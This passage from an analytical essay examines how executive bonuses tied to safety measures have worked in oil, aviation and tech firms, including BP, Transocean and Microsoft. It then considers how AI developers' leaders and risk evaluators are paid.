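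The effect of a new bonus seems to depend on the incentives that people already have. Bartel describes an experiment at Chinese electronics factories in which bonuses for output increased production, but also increased defects among workers whose basic pay was a flat hourly rate. Defects did not rise among workers who already earned piece rates, meaning pay per item, possibly because they were already working close to their limit.

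*Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) challenges the standard prediction more directly. According to Klein's *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (2012), the argument is that an employer who pays by the piece may appear to be good at monitoring in general, so workers also take more care over things the employer can't easily check. By the same reasoning, a safety bonus might convince an executive that the board is paying attention to safety and would notice if research declined.

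How a safety bonus moves effort depends on what executives infer from it. Holmström (2018), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, notes that performance indicators can have surprisingly strong effects even when bonuses are modest, because employees want to know what their superiors value. An executive could take a target for release tests as a sign that the board cares about safety in general or just about release tests.

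Some of the effort a bonus attracts may also be worthless. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, the American bank, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. An AI developer could split one evaluation into three, or run tests that it knows the model will pass. Some of the extra operational work in the example would then do nothing for safety, and the developer would still be doing less research.

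### The case for weak incentives

If a company can't measure an important task, it may do better to pay less for the tasks it can measure. Holmström and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay when there are two tasks and only one has a measure. With the cost function used above, and with operational safety as the measured task and research as the unmeasured one, the rate is

(*V*₂ − *gV*₃)/(1 + *rσ*²(1 − *g*²))

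Here *V*₂ and *V*₃ are the values to the company of a little more operational safety and a little more research, *r* is the executive's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the random error in the operational measure. A noisy measure makes the bottom of the fraction larger and the best rate smaller, since the company has to compensate the executive for bearing the risk. The top subtracts the value of the research that operational work displaces. When *g* is 0.2 and research is worth five times as much at the margin, the top is zero. The best bonus for operational safety is then no bonus, even if the company can measure it perfectly. (The corresponding figure in the three-task example was six, because the bonus also reduced product effort and so relieved some of the pressure on research.)

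In the extreme case, a builder renovates a house for a customer who can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If an hour on one is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, any bonus for speed moves all of the builder's effort to speed. With a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide the time as the customer asks. This assumes that people will do some work without extra pay because they don't mind it or even enjoy it. That seems reasonable for many safety researchers, though executives may enjoy launching products at least as much.

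Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Holmström and Milgrom report that franchise holders, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive for either sales or profit. Even with a strong incentive to sell, a franchise holder has reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value, whereas an employed manager with a large sales bonus might let it decline. Long-horizon safety research resembles that upkeep because its value won't appear in this year's accounts. An executive with a large shareholding is somewhere between the two, although shares reflect the company's value and not the safety of its models.

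Roberts (2010), in *Designing incentives in organizations*, likewise argues that the ideal incentives within firms are very often weak. MIT Sloan reported Holmström's summary as "Don't incentivize competing tasks."

This advice can go badly wrong if a board applies it only to safety. If executives still have strong product incentives, removing their safety bonus will not make them neutral between tasks. In the three-task example, cutting the operational reward from 0.4 to 0.2 eliminates operational safety work, while research rises only from 0.18 to 0.21. Combined safety effort falls by more than 40%, and product effort grows. Holmström suggests that something similar happened at BP, where a push for measurable results in exploration compromised safety and contributed to the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

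A board that applied the theory consistently would also cut the product reward. Cutting it from 1 to 0.6, while leaving both safety rewards at 0.4, raises effort on operational safety and research to 0.25 each. Research gains exactly as much as it lost when the board doubled the operational reward. But product effort falls by almost half, to 0.50, which few boards would accept while competitors were paying their executives to move faster.

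A company may not want weak incentives for measured work if much of the benefit of its research goes to others. Hellmann and Thiele (2011), in *Incentives and Innovation*, modelled employees who choose between measured standard tasks and innovations that fall outside the measures. In the model, firms weakened incentives for standard tasks when the innovations were useful mainly inside the firm, and strengthened them when the innovations were less specific to the firm. A method for understanding an AI model's reasoning could be useful to every developer, so a company's interest in such research may differ from the public's.

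The board could instead add a reward for research. Holmström shows that when tasks are perfect substitutes, an employee will do both only if the rewards are equal. When tasks compete only partly, a much smaller reward is enough. In the example, raising the research reward from 0.40 to 0.47 keeps research at 0.18 after the operational reward doubles. But a measure to base this reward on is hard to find, and a poor one would create its own distortions.

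Companies have successfully rebalanced pay in less extreme cases. Bartel describes an international law firm that had paid its partners solely for the hours they billed to clients. The firm reduced that commission and added a bonus for work such as training junior lawyers, based on both objective measures and superiors' judgement. Partners billed fewer hours and did more of the other work. A distributor of heating and plumbing products had less success with a scorecard of 16 equally weighted measures. Profits did not rise overall, but they did rise in branches with more experienced managers, who seemed to better understand how to respond to the scorecard.

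### Weights and target difficulty

The rewards in the model differ from the percentages in a bonus plan. Matějka and Ray (2014), in *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets*, point out that a bonus for reaching a target motivates effort only if more effort changes the chance of reaching it. If the safety team is sure to meet or miss the target, the bonus rewards no additional work, however large it is. The same is true at the two ends of the bonus schedule that worried Jensen.

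A survey of 1,217 companies and business units about their annual bonus plans found that, on average, 65% of the target bonus depended on the unit's own financial targets, 14% on non-financial targets and 16% on a superior's judgement. More than half of the plans had only one target. Respondents gave themselves a 69% chance of meeting their financial targets and a 73% to 79% chance of meeting most kinds of non-financial target. Within the same company, most kinds of non-financial target were also significantly easier than the financial ones.

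A safety target that followed this pattern would have a small weight and a fairly easy threshold. It would probably displace little research, but would also add little operational safety and leave financial targets with most of their influence. By contrast, a large bonus with a demanding target could substantially change what executives do, for better or worse.

When companies strongly feared losing their managers, a heavier weight on financial targets went with easier targets. Raising the weight from 50% to 100% of the bonus was associated with an increase in the estimated chance of meeting the targets from 71% to 84%. When the fear was weak, the same increase in weight was associated with a fall from 71% to 64%. A developer that gave safety a large weight but worried about rivals hiring its executives might therefore choose an easy safety target, so the stated weight would exaggerate the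 incentive.

These figures come mainly from financial executives at small and medium-sized private companies. The published version, *Balancing difficulty of performance targets*, has a narrower sample of 877 respondents, of whom only 11% had bonuses covering several years and 26% received equity. Annual bonuses were the main incentive for most of them, so the pattern may not carry over to senior executives with large shareholdings.

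## What safety bonuses did in oil, aviation and other hazardous industries

BP was already paying refinery staff partly for safety when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, tied a quarter of its executives' 2010 bonuses to safety, and the rig exploded that April, killing 11. Investigators and regulators later made much of both bonus plans public. Both plans relied heavily on injury rates, and both companies had good scores while serious dangers went uncorrected.

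### Everyday injuries and rare disasters

Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing rare, catastrophic failures of a plant or system, such as explosions and large releases of toxic gas. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, based its review of BP's five American refineries on this distinction. A company can do well at personal safety and badly at process safety, because a campaign about seat belts and handrails doesn't stop a pipe from corroding.

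Safety indicators also differ in when they detect a problem. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators track the condition of safeguards before anything goes wrong, such as by counting overdue inspections.

| | Lagging indicators | Leading indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Injuries per 200,000 hours worked | Observations of whether workers follow safety rules |
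| Process safety | Fires, explosions and leaks | Overdue inspections, untested relief valves, unresolved safety recommendations |

Leading indicators are a poor basis for bonuses when they track the wrong hazard. In 2004, staff at the Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations of people at work under an expanded safety programme. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's final report on the disaster, the programme did not typically examine safety systems, management or anything related to process safety. The observations therefore had little to do with the risk of an explosion.

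### What Texas City paid for

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack open to the air, and the vapour ignited. Managers had known before the restart that three pieces of equipment were faulty, including the instrument that measured the level in the tower, but had not had them repaired.

Every employee at the Texas City refinery took part in an annual bonus plan. The target bonus ranged from about 6% of base pay for hourly workers to 40% for the plant manager. The CSB found that half the bonus depended on "cost leadership" and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, an official US statistic that leaves out deaths.

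For a plant manager with a salary of $200,000, those weights would put $40,000 of target bonus on costs and $8,000 on injuries. The Baker Panel gives a higher figure for safety, typically 30% of the plan, which would be $24,000 for this manager. The difference may be because the Panel was describing BP's general framework and the CSB was describing one refinery. The two reports also differ on the individual performance contracts that senior managers had. The Panel says health, safety, security and environment made up about 30% of these contracts, while the CSB says health, safety and environment typically made up less than 20%.

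The reports agree that managers' pay before the explosion did not depend on process safety. The refinery's process safety team tracked inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of safety recommendations, but none of these figures counted toward bonuses at the time.

Three workers died in two accidents at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004. That July, after the first death, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. BP later raised the site's bonus scores, and the refinery's leader thanked supervisors for the safety work that had prompted the increase.

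Other figures were much worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP's use of the injury rate seems to have done harm both in judging safety and in setting pay. Its senior refining executives considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. They might well have made the same mistake if nobody's bonus had depended on those rates. Tying bonuses to the injury rate probably made it more prominent, but the CSB's evidence isn't enough to separate the two effects.

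### Costs now, benefits on someone else's watch

The Baker Panel describes a timing problem much like that of long-horizon safety research. A manager can estimate quite accurately what an extra inspection or training course will cost this year, but the benefit is a small reduction in the chance of an accident, spread over an unknown period, and may not be visible for many years. Cutting the inspection may also do no apparent harm for a long time. BP's performance contracts concentrated on profit, production, environmental results and injuries, all of which it could measure within a year.

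After a series of incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, an internal task force concluded that the company was too focused on cutting short-term costs and that its performance contracts reinforced this focus. The Panel thought BP had the same problem in the United States.

Texas City also had eight plant managers between 2000 and the Panel's report in January 2007. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion said that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because, like budgets, it counted for or against them while they were in charge. Saving money on equipment maintenance was more acceptable, they said, because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". Dechow and Sloan looked for the same short horizon in chief executives within a few years of retirement, but managers at Texas City typically had about a year.

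The evidence doesn't establish that the bonus plan caused the explosion. A BP study in 2002 traced the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending, including years before the merger, when Amoco owned the refinery. Capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. The bonus plan that the CSB examined can't have caused cuts that came before it, although it may have given managers less reason to reverse them. The Panel had instructions not to look for the causes of the accident, and it found too little information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs.

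Differences among BP's refineries also suggest that bonuses alone don't explain attitudes to safety. All five refineries followed the same broad bonus framework, and all five had significant process safety problems. But when the Panel asked operators whether their refinery encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, 23% at Texas City and 30% at Toledo disagreed, compared with 1% at Cherry Point, where the culture largely dated from before BP bought the refinery.

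### A process safety bonus that may have worked

Texas City does offer one example of what may happen when pay includes a process safety measure, because BP removed one. The refinery had a target of completing 90% of its process safety action items, which are the repairs and changes recommended after audits, investigations and hazard reviews. It completed 95% in 2002 and only 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP took the measure out of the bonus formula in 2003. (This sits uneasily with the Baker Panel's statement that BP had historically set no process safety targets in its refinery bonus plans.)

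The timing fits, and the manager was well placed to know. But this was one refinery in a period of budget pressure and repeated reorganisation, either of which could have slowed the work. The 95% may also overstate the bonus's effect, because people paid to close items have a reason to close them only on paper. The consultants at Texas City warned of a "check the box" mentality in which people completed the form and stopped paying attention to the risk. This is still the most encouraging evidence from either company. It suggests that a bonus can keep people working on unglamorous preventive tasks, provided someone has already listed them.

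If the bonus at Texas City worked, it got known repairs finished, but it would not have given anyone a reason to look for hazards that the audits had missed.

After the explosion, BP cut its chief executive's bonus by 40% in a year of record profits, and the Panel inferred that the accident was at least part of the reason. Senior executives in refining and marketing received bonuses averaging 13% less than those of their peers in BP's other businesses, but the Panel did not think this was enough to show that BP had held them accountable. BP dismissed six people over the accident, all of them hourly workers or low-level supervisors. By early 2007, it was adding better process safety measures to refinery managers' contracts and the general bonus plan, and its board had begun to track leading and lagging indicators.

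Three years later, BP was the operator of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when it blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Exploration was a separate business with its own managers, so the blowout is little evidence of how well the new refinery measures worked. It does show that improving the measures in the part of a company that has just had a disaster may leave other parts exposed.

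### Transocean's best year

In its April 2011 proxy statement, which asked shareholders to vote on pay and other matters, Transocean acknowledged the "tragic loss of life in the Gulf of Mexico", then said that by its two statistical measures "we recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the safety claim the corporate public relations blunder of the year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote to the company repeatedly during 2011, asking it to justify the statement and explain the bonuses. The full bonus calculation appears in Transocean's amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*.

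Half of the safety score came from the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of work-related deaths, illnesses and injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. The target was 0.73, a 5% improvement on the year before, and the result was 0.74. The other half came from Transocean's own measure, the total potential severity rate. Managers scored each incident by how bad it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and the company divided the total by hours worked. The target was 38.0, and the company beat it with a rate of 35.4.

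Each measure paid 100% at target, 150% for a result 10% better and 75% for a result 10% worse, with linear interpolation in between. For the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, this formula produced payouts for Transocean's executives of 95.2% on the incident rate and 134.8% on the severity rate, for an above-target average of 115%.

On the chief executive's recommendation, the board's pay committee then used its discretion to set the payout for the incident rate to zero because of the deaths, but it did not change the payout for the severity rate.

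| Measure | Weight | Payout by formula | Payout after the committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | 12.5% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Cash flow against annual budget | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| New planning software | 15% | About 187% | About 187% |
| Whole bonus | 100% | About 57% | 44.8% |

(The filing gives 173% for the software project, but its own scales and the 44.8% total both imply about 187%.)

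An executive with a target bonus of $1 million would have received about $568,000 under the formula and $448,000 after the committee's decision. The software project contributed $280,000 of the final amount, and safety nearly $170,000. The largest loss came from the cash flow measure, which would have paid $500,000 if the company had met its budget. The disaster presumably contributed to that shortfall, so executives may have lost more pay for it through the financial half of the plan than through the safety part.

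By Transocean's definitions, both safety measures counted the deaths of its own nine employees, although Barr wrote that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. Counting them is arguably more troubling than ignoring them, because they made so little difference to the bonus. The company's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means roughly 150 recordable cases, of which the nine deaths were 6%. At 30 points each, the deaths account for at most 270 of the 7,133 severity points. Recalculating the whole bonus without the deaths in either measure raises it by less than six percentage points, which is a little under $60,000 for an executive with a $1 million target.

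The claim about the best year in the company's history also relied on a severity rate that Transocean had tracked only since 2007. The company changed how it calculated the rate in 2009. The 2010 figure of 35.4 was worse than the 34.0 originally calculated for 2008, and became an improvement only when the company recalculated the 2008 rate by the new method, which gave 43.5. The incident rate did fall every year, from 0.86 in 2008 to 0.77 in 2009 and 0.74 in 2010, but deaths rose from two to four to nine over the same three years.

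Even the fall from 0.77 to 0.74 may have been luck. With about 150 cases a year, random variation alone would typically move the total up or down by about 12 cases, or 8%, and the improvement was only 4%. A lucky year with 12 fewer cases would have raised the payout on this measure from 95% to well over 130%, even if the rigs were no safer.

### Penalties after the event

Transocean's pay committee cancelled the safety part of the bonus for 2008, largely because two workers had died. For 2009, after four deaths in four different regions, it cancelled the executives' entire bonus. That is about the heaviest penalty an annual bonus plan can impose, but the worst accident in the company's recent history happened the following year.

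This doesn't prove that the penalty was useless, because nobody knows how 2010 would have gone without it. But the committee's later pay decisions give reason to doubt that it was very strong. In November 2010, seven months after the explosion, the committee gave three executives special retention awards, each worth $600,000 to $800,000 in shares that would vest over three years. In February 2011 it raised the chief executive's salary from $900,000 to $1.1 million and the target value of his yearly share award from $5.4 million to $6.6 million. These sums are far larger than the safety bonus it had withheld. The company cited competition for executives in explaining the retention awards, and market comparisons in explaining the salary.

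Public criticism reduced the bonuses a little further. Ken Salazar, then Secretary of the Interior, said that Transocean was "at least at some fault" for the accident (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*). Within days the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. They gave up about $250,000 of the $898,282 that five of them had received (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Transocean Execs Give Up Fraction of Their Bonuses*, 2011). Safety had a quarter of the weight in the bonus plan but accounted for about 38% of the payout, because the two financial measures paid nothing.

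Discretion of this kind corrects a formula's most embarrassing results, but only after a visible accident has killed someone. A committee reviewing Transocean's rigs in March 2010 would have seen a record-low incident rate for the previous year and no obvious reason to worry about the Macondo well.

### Do safety bonuses hide injuries?

A low injury rate can mean that fewer people are getting hurt or that workers are reporting fewer injuries. After a serious accident at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, the Chemical Safety Board found that the plant's bonus structure may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, incidents and near misses, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The finding describes a possible effect and includes no count of unreported injuries.

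The Texas City refinery under-reported incidents. The unit that exploded had eight earlier incidents involving the same disposal system. Staff did not record three of them in any database, and the refinery investigated only two as safety incidents. A team that examined a serious fire in 2004 wrote that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes".

It's less clear that the bonus was the main incentive. An hourly worker earning $60,000 would have had a target bonus of about $3,600, and with a 10% weight on safety, only $360 of it would have depended on the site's injury rate. Hiding one injury would protect a small fraction of that. When workers at Texas City and Toledo told the Baker Panel that incidents went unreported, they mostly talked about blame and retaliation, or said that nothing would happen if they did report. Managers had larger bonuses and more influence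 over what others reported, so pay could have affected reporting through them. A plan that covers everybody on the site might also lead colleagues to pressure an injured worker not to report. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither report measured them.

Transocean's severity rate had a related weakness. The managers responsible for the rig where an incident took place filled in the report used to score it, although the company reviewed their assessments. They had to judge what could have happened, which leaves more room for optimism than counting actual outcomes.

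Under-reporting does more damage to process safety than to injury statistics, because near misses are among the few early signs of a rare disaster. Without reports of them, a company has to learn about its hazards from the disasters themselves.

### Why a year is too short to see a rare harm

Suppose one plant has a 2% chance of a major accident each year and another has a 1% chance. The second is twice as safe, but in any given year the first has a 98% chance of no accident and the second has a 99% chance. Even over ten years, the more dangerous plant has an 82% chance of no accident, compared with 90% for the safer one. A board that judges the two managers by their accidents will nearly always give them the same score.

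The incentive is weak for the same reason. If an accident would cost the manager a full $1 million bonus, halving the risk from 2% to 1% is worth an average of $10,000 a year to the manager. The manager could earn more by raising profit by one point, which pays $25,000 just below target under the schedule described earlier. To compete with the profit incentive, the penalty would have to be many times larger than a year's bonus, and the manager would have to still be in the job when the accident happened.

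Because major accidents are rare, it is also hard to judge the changes that companies make after a disaster. Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in its bonuses in 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The railway Norfolk Southern added safety to its executives' bonuses after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023. At either company, neither several years without a major accident nor a new accident would be strong evidence of whether the bonuses had worked.

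A company with hundreds of injuries a year, by contrast, can detect a large drop in the rate and reward it. BP's personal safety record improved significantly while the company was emphasising and rewarding personal safety. Some of that improvement may have come from under-reporting, but the Panel treated it as a real achievement. It criticised BP for taking the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

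A yearly bonus meant to prevent rare harms has to rely on leading indicators, and those depend on knowing how the disaster would happen. Refinery engineers know from past accidents that blocked relief valves and corroded pipes cause explosions, so they can count untested valves with some confidence that the number matters. A board has much less to count when researchers are still studying how a system might fail.

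## What the leaders of AI developers are paid for

Most of the managers in the corporate studies and accident reports had little or no stake in their companies beyond their pay. Several leaders of AI developers founded the company they run, and their shares are worth thousands of times their salaries. An annual safety bonus would mean much less to them than it meant to a refinery manager. The closest working example is at Microsoft, where part of the chief executive's annual bonus has depended on security since mid-2024. The bonus is based mainly on the company's budget.

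### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $18 million for 2025, and Daniela Amodei, its president, received $16.4 million, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report on the company's plans to list on the stock market. Both were paid mostly in stock and options. Anthropic says it pays its seven co-founders equally, so the difference presumably comes from other benefits.

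Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each Amodei earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. During 2026 each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later if certain conditions are met. The units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years, starting after the listing, as long as the holder stays at the company. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, making each Amodei's 2026 units worth about $244 million.

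The reported conditions therefore reward staying at Anthropic and taking it public. Neither KSL nor Gerut mentions an annual bonus or a safety condition, and KSL describes the package as salary, equity and other benefits. Anthropic may still have such a bonus, because news reports can leave out small items.

An ordinary-sized bonus would hardly matter to the founders. Each holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth at least $19 billion at the offer price. A 1% change in the share price changes the value of that stake by more than $190 million, over 130 times the new salary. A $1 million safety bonus would be worth about as much as a 0.005% rise in the share price. A director at the pay-data firm Equilar told Reuters that founders with this much equity can live off it and don't need to worry about their pay in any one year.

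The founders have pledged to give 80% of their stock to charity, although the pledge is not legally binding. For a founder who cares only about the remaining 20%, the $1 million bonus is still only worth as much as a share-price rise of about 0.03%. A founder who wants the donations to do a lot of good may also care about the value of the pledged shares.

Equal pay may protect research more than the pledge does. Gerut infers from the founders' matching holdings that all seven received the same recent grants. Chris Olah, known for his interpretability research, therefore appears to get the same awards as the chief executive. No founder earns more by moving from research to products, which is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom would recommend when tasks compete for a person's attention. But all seven gain when the share price rises, and a successful product will usually raise it sooner than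 a discovery about how models reason.

Anthropic has tried to limit commercial pressure through its corporate structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' own entity has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders. Directors chosen by the trust could decide to reward long-horizon safety research, but the structure does not require it.

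### SpaceX, OpenAI and Alphabet

SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. KSL reports that SpaceX paid Elon Musk $54,080 as its chief executive in 2025, so almost all of his compensation depends on shares. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, it gave Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both require the company to reach certain market values. One also requires data centres in space, and the other requires a human colony on Mars. According to KSL, the Mars award requires a market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people living on the planet. Gerut estimates that the awards could together be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

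These targets are long-term, but they give Musk little reason to support long-horizon safety research, which would help earn the awards only if it raised SpaceX's market value or helped with the other goals. The data-centre condition rewards building more computing capacity, whatever the company uses it for. Tying an executive's pay to results over a longer period does not help safety research unless those results include safety.

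OpenAI is privately owned and does not publish the annual pay disclosures that American listed companies must make. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and a tax return from its non-profit parent put his pay for that year at about $76,000. Neither fact shows what Altman or OpenAI's other leaders receive now, or what their pay depends on. But OpenAI was releasing products quickly in 2023 even though Altman, by his own account, had no equity, so pay is evidently not the only source of pressure to release products. Changing how leaders are paid may not remove that pressure.

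Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, reported pay of $10.9 million for Sundar Pichai in 2025, of which $8.8 million was for his personal security. KSL also gives a much larger figure of $213.9 million for "compensation actually paid", an official measure that includes changes in the value of unvested shares. Alphabet has usually given Pichai a large stock award every three years. The December 2022 award had no safety condition. Part of it depended on how Alphabet's shares performed against those of other large American companies, and the rest depended on Pichai staying.

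### How security entered pay at Microsoft

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in spring 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on its security plans.

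The first effect on Satya Nadella's pay came through discretion rather than a new measure. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, and he received $5.2 million instead of the $10.66 million the usual calculation would have given him. His total pay still rose to about $79 million because most of it was stock. Without the cut, it would have been 6% to 7% higher.

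Security became a regular part of the bonus in fiscal 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) lists Nadella's targets as a bonus of 300% of salary and a stock award worth $50 million.

| Part of Nadella's target pay, fiscal 2025 | Value | Share of total | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% | Fixed |
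| Cash bonus, financial | $5.25 million | 8.75% | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus, security | $750,000 | 1.25% | Directors' assessment |
| Cash bonus, products and customers | $750,000 | 1.25% | Directors' assessment |
| Cash bonus, culture | $750,000 | 1.25% | Directors' assessment |
| Stock award | $50 million | 83.3% | Revenue growth and share returns |

The financial part is a budget-linked bonus in the strict sense, because Microsoft based the revenue and income targets on its internal operating budget for the year. The directors scored each of the other three parts out of 200%. Nadella's security score was 140%, the lowest of the three, and accounted for $1.05 million of his $9.555 million cash bonus.

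If the score could have ranged from zero to 200%, the security measure could have paid Nadella between nothing and $1.5 million. The maximum is 2.5% of his target pay and about 1.6% of the $96.4 million that Microsoft reported for him. A score of zero would have paid him $750,000 less than meeting the target. The year before, his pay was cut by about seven times that amount at his own request, without a formula.

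The measure may have a larger effect than the lost money alone would. Microsoft publishes the score, and a chief executive may dislike a public score of 40% for security much more than the resulting loss of $450,000. Holmström's point about indicators applies here too, since senior staff can see that the board now considers security worth listing separately.

### What the security score rewarded

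Microsoft lists several results that influenced Nadella's security score, including a company-wide security programme with the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, progress in areas such as protecting identity systems and detecting threats, and faster response to incidents. It also lists a new programme with European governments, coordination with officials over emerging threats, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals in the United States.

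The number of engineers is an input and several of the other items are activities, so an outsider can't tell from the list whether fewer attacks succeeded. Microsoft calls its progress "quantifiable" but doesn't give the quantities in its explanation of the score. That may be unavoidable in a public document, since a company has good reasons not to publish exact details of its weaknesses, but it means shareholders must rely heavily on the directors' judgement.

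Judgement has an advantage over a count of completed tasks because directors can give credit for unfinished work, and the security programme will take several years. But the directors were scoring one fiscal year, and the results they cited were things Microsoft had done or could show progress on by the end of it.

These results concern cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI safety but is much narrower. Protecting a model's weights from theft is operational safety work, but securing a hospital's email has little to do with whether an AI system behaves as intended. Responsible AI appears in Nadella's assessment as part of an item about leadership on AI policy, one of six items under culture. If the directors had weighted the six equally, which they probably didn't, that item would have accounted for $125,000 of target pay, or about 0.2% of the total.

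Security had somewhat more weight in the pay of other senior executives. Half of their cash bonus depended on the directors' assessment, compared with 30% for Nadella. If the three categories in that assessment counted equally, security was worth about $417,000 at target to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, or 1.8% of her $23 million target pay. Microsoft also varied the indicators with each executive's job. The published results for the head of marketing mention security mainly as something customers should do with Microsoft's help.

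### A stock award with yearly targets

The other 83% of Nadella's target pay was a performance stock award that depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business: Azure and other cloud services, the rest of Microsoft's commercial cloud business, consumer services, and Xbox content and services. Security was not one of the award's measures.

The award covers three years, but Microsoft sets the revenue targets each year to match that year's business plan. Each year's results therefore count toward a third of each of three overlapping awards. Because Nadella's target award had been $50 million since fiscal 2022, about $50 million of stock at target value depended on the revenue measures for fiscal 2025. Xbox had a weight of 15%, or $7.5 million. Ten times as much of Nadella's target pay thus depended on revenue growth in video games as on security, even though Microsoft says Nadella has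 made security its top priority.

Only one part of the award depends on all three years together, a multiplier based on Microsoft's share returns relative to the other companies in the S&P 500. It can reduce the payout by a quarter or increase it by half. The award that finished in June 2025 also used some measures other than revenue in its first two years, such as the number of LinkedIn sessions. Without the multiplier, it would have paid about 108% of target, and the multiplier raised this to about 162%. The target value was $50 million, so the increase was worth nearly $27 million at the share price used to set the award.

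Share returns could give Nadella an indirect reason to care about security, because a severe breach might drive customers away and lower the share price. The same could be true of a disaster involving an AI model. But the share price would fall only if investors expected Microsoft itself to bear the cost, and many breaches do little lasting damage to a large company's shares.

In its 2026 proxy statement, Microsoft asks shareholders to approve $90.6 million in pay for Nadella, about 6% less than the year before, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). The article cites a report by The Information that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus. *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*, an Italian article from Multiplayer.it, adds that every other business met or exceeded its target.

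In the 2025 plan, Xbox growth was a measure for the stock award and affected the cash bonus only through Microsoft's total revenue and income. Either Microsoft changed the plan for 2026 or the reports confused the two awards. Neither article gives the 2026 security score, so it is hard to tell whether the security measure affected Nadella's pay at all in its second year, but the weakness in video games evidently did.

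### The vote at Meta

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal for a study of whether to link executives' pay to child safety. It received 3.4% of the vote.

The argument for linking executive pay to child safety at Meta is that the company earns more when people, including teenagers, spend more time on its services, so pay that depends only on growth may encourage executives to tolerate harm. A study of the link would also not have committed the company to anything. The argument against the link is that directors can already consider safety when they set pay, and that a simple measure, such as the number of abusive accounts removed, could mislead them.

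Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls roughly 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so no proposal can pass without his support. The proposal received 3.4% of all votes. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, it received about 9% of the remaining votes. That is still very low, and his control does not explain why most other shareholders declined to support the proposal.

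Linking bonuses to child safety might have had little effect on Zuckerberg, who for years has taken a salary of $1 and no bonus. It would mainly have changed the pay of the executives who report to him. They make many of the daily decisions about child safety, but Zuckerberg can overrule them because he holds a majority of the votes.

### Should risk evaluators receive equity?

AI developers also employ people to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. Adam Scholl argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that these employees have a serious conflict of interest. Developers pay them partly in shares, and the shares will probably lose value if the company stops or delays a release. Scholl proposes paying them entirely in cash.

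Suppose an evaluator holds $1 million of shares and expects that delaying a model would reduce the company's value by 3%. Recommending the delay would cost the evaluator $30,000, but it would cost nothing if the $1 million were in cash. That loss is not enormous, but it could affect a close decision, because people with money at stake can persuade themselves that an ambiguous test result is reassuring.

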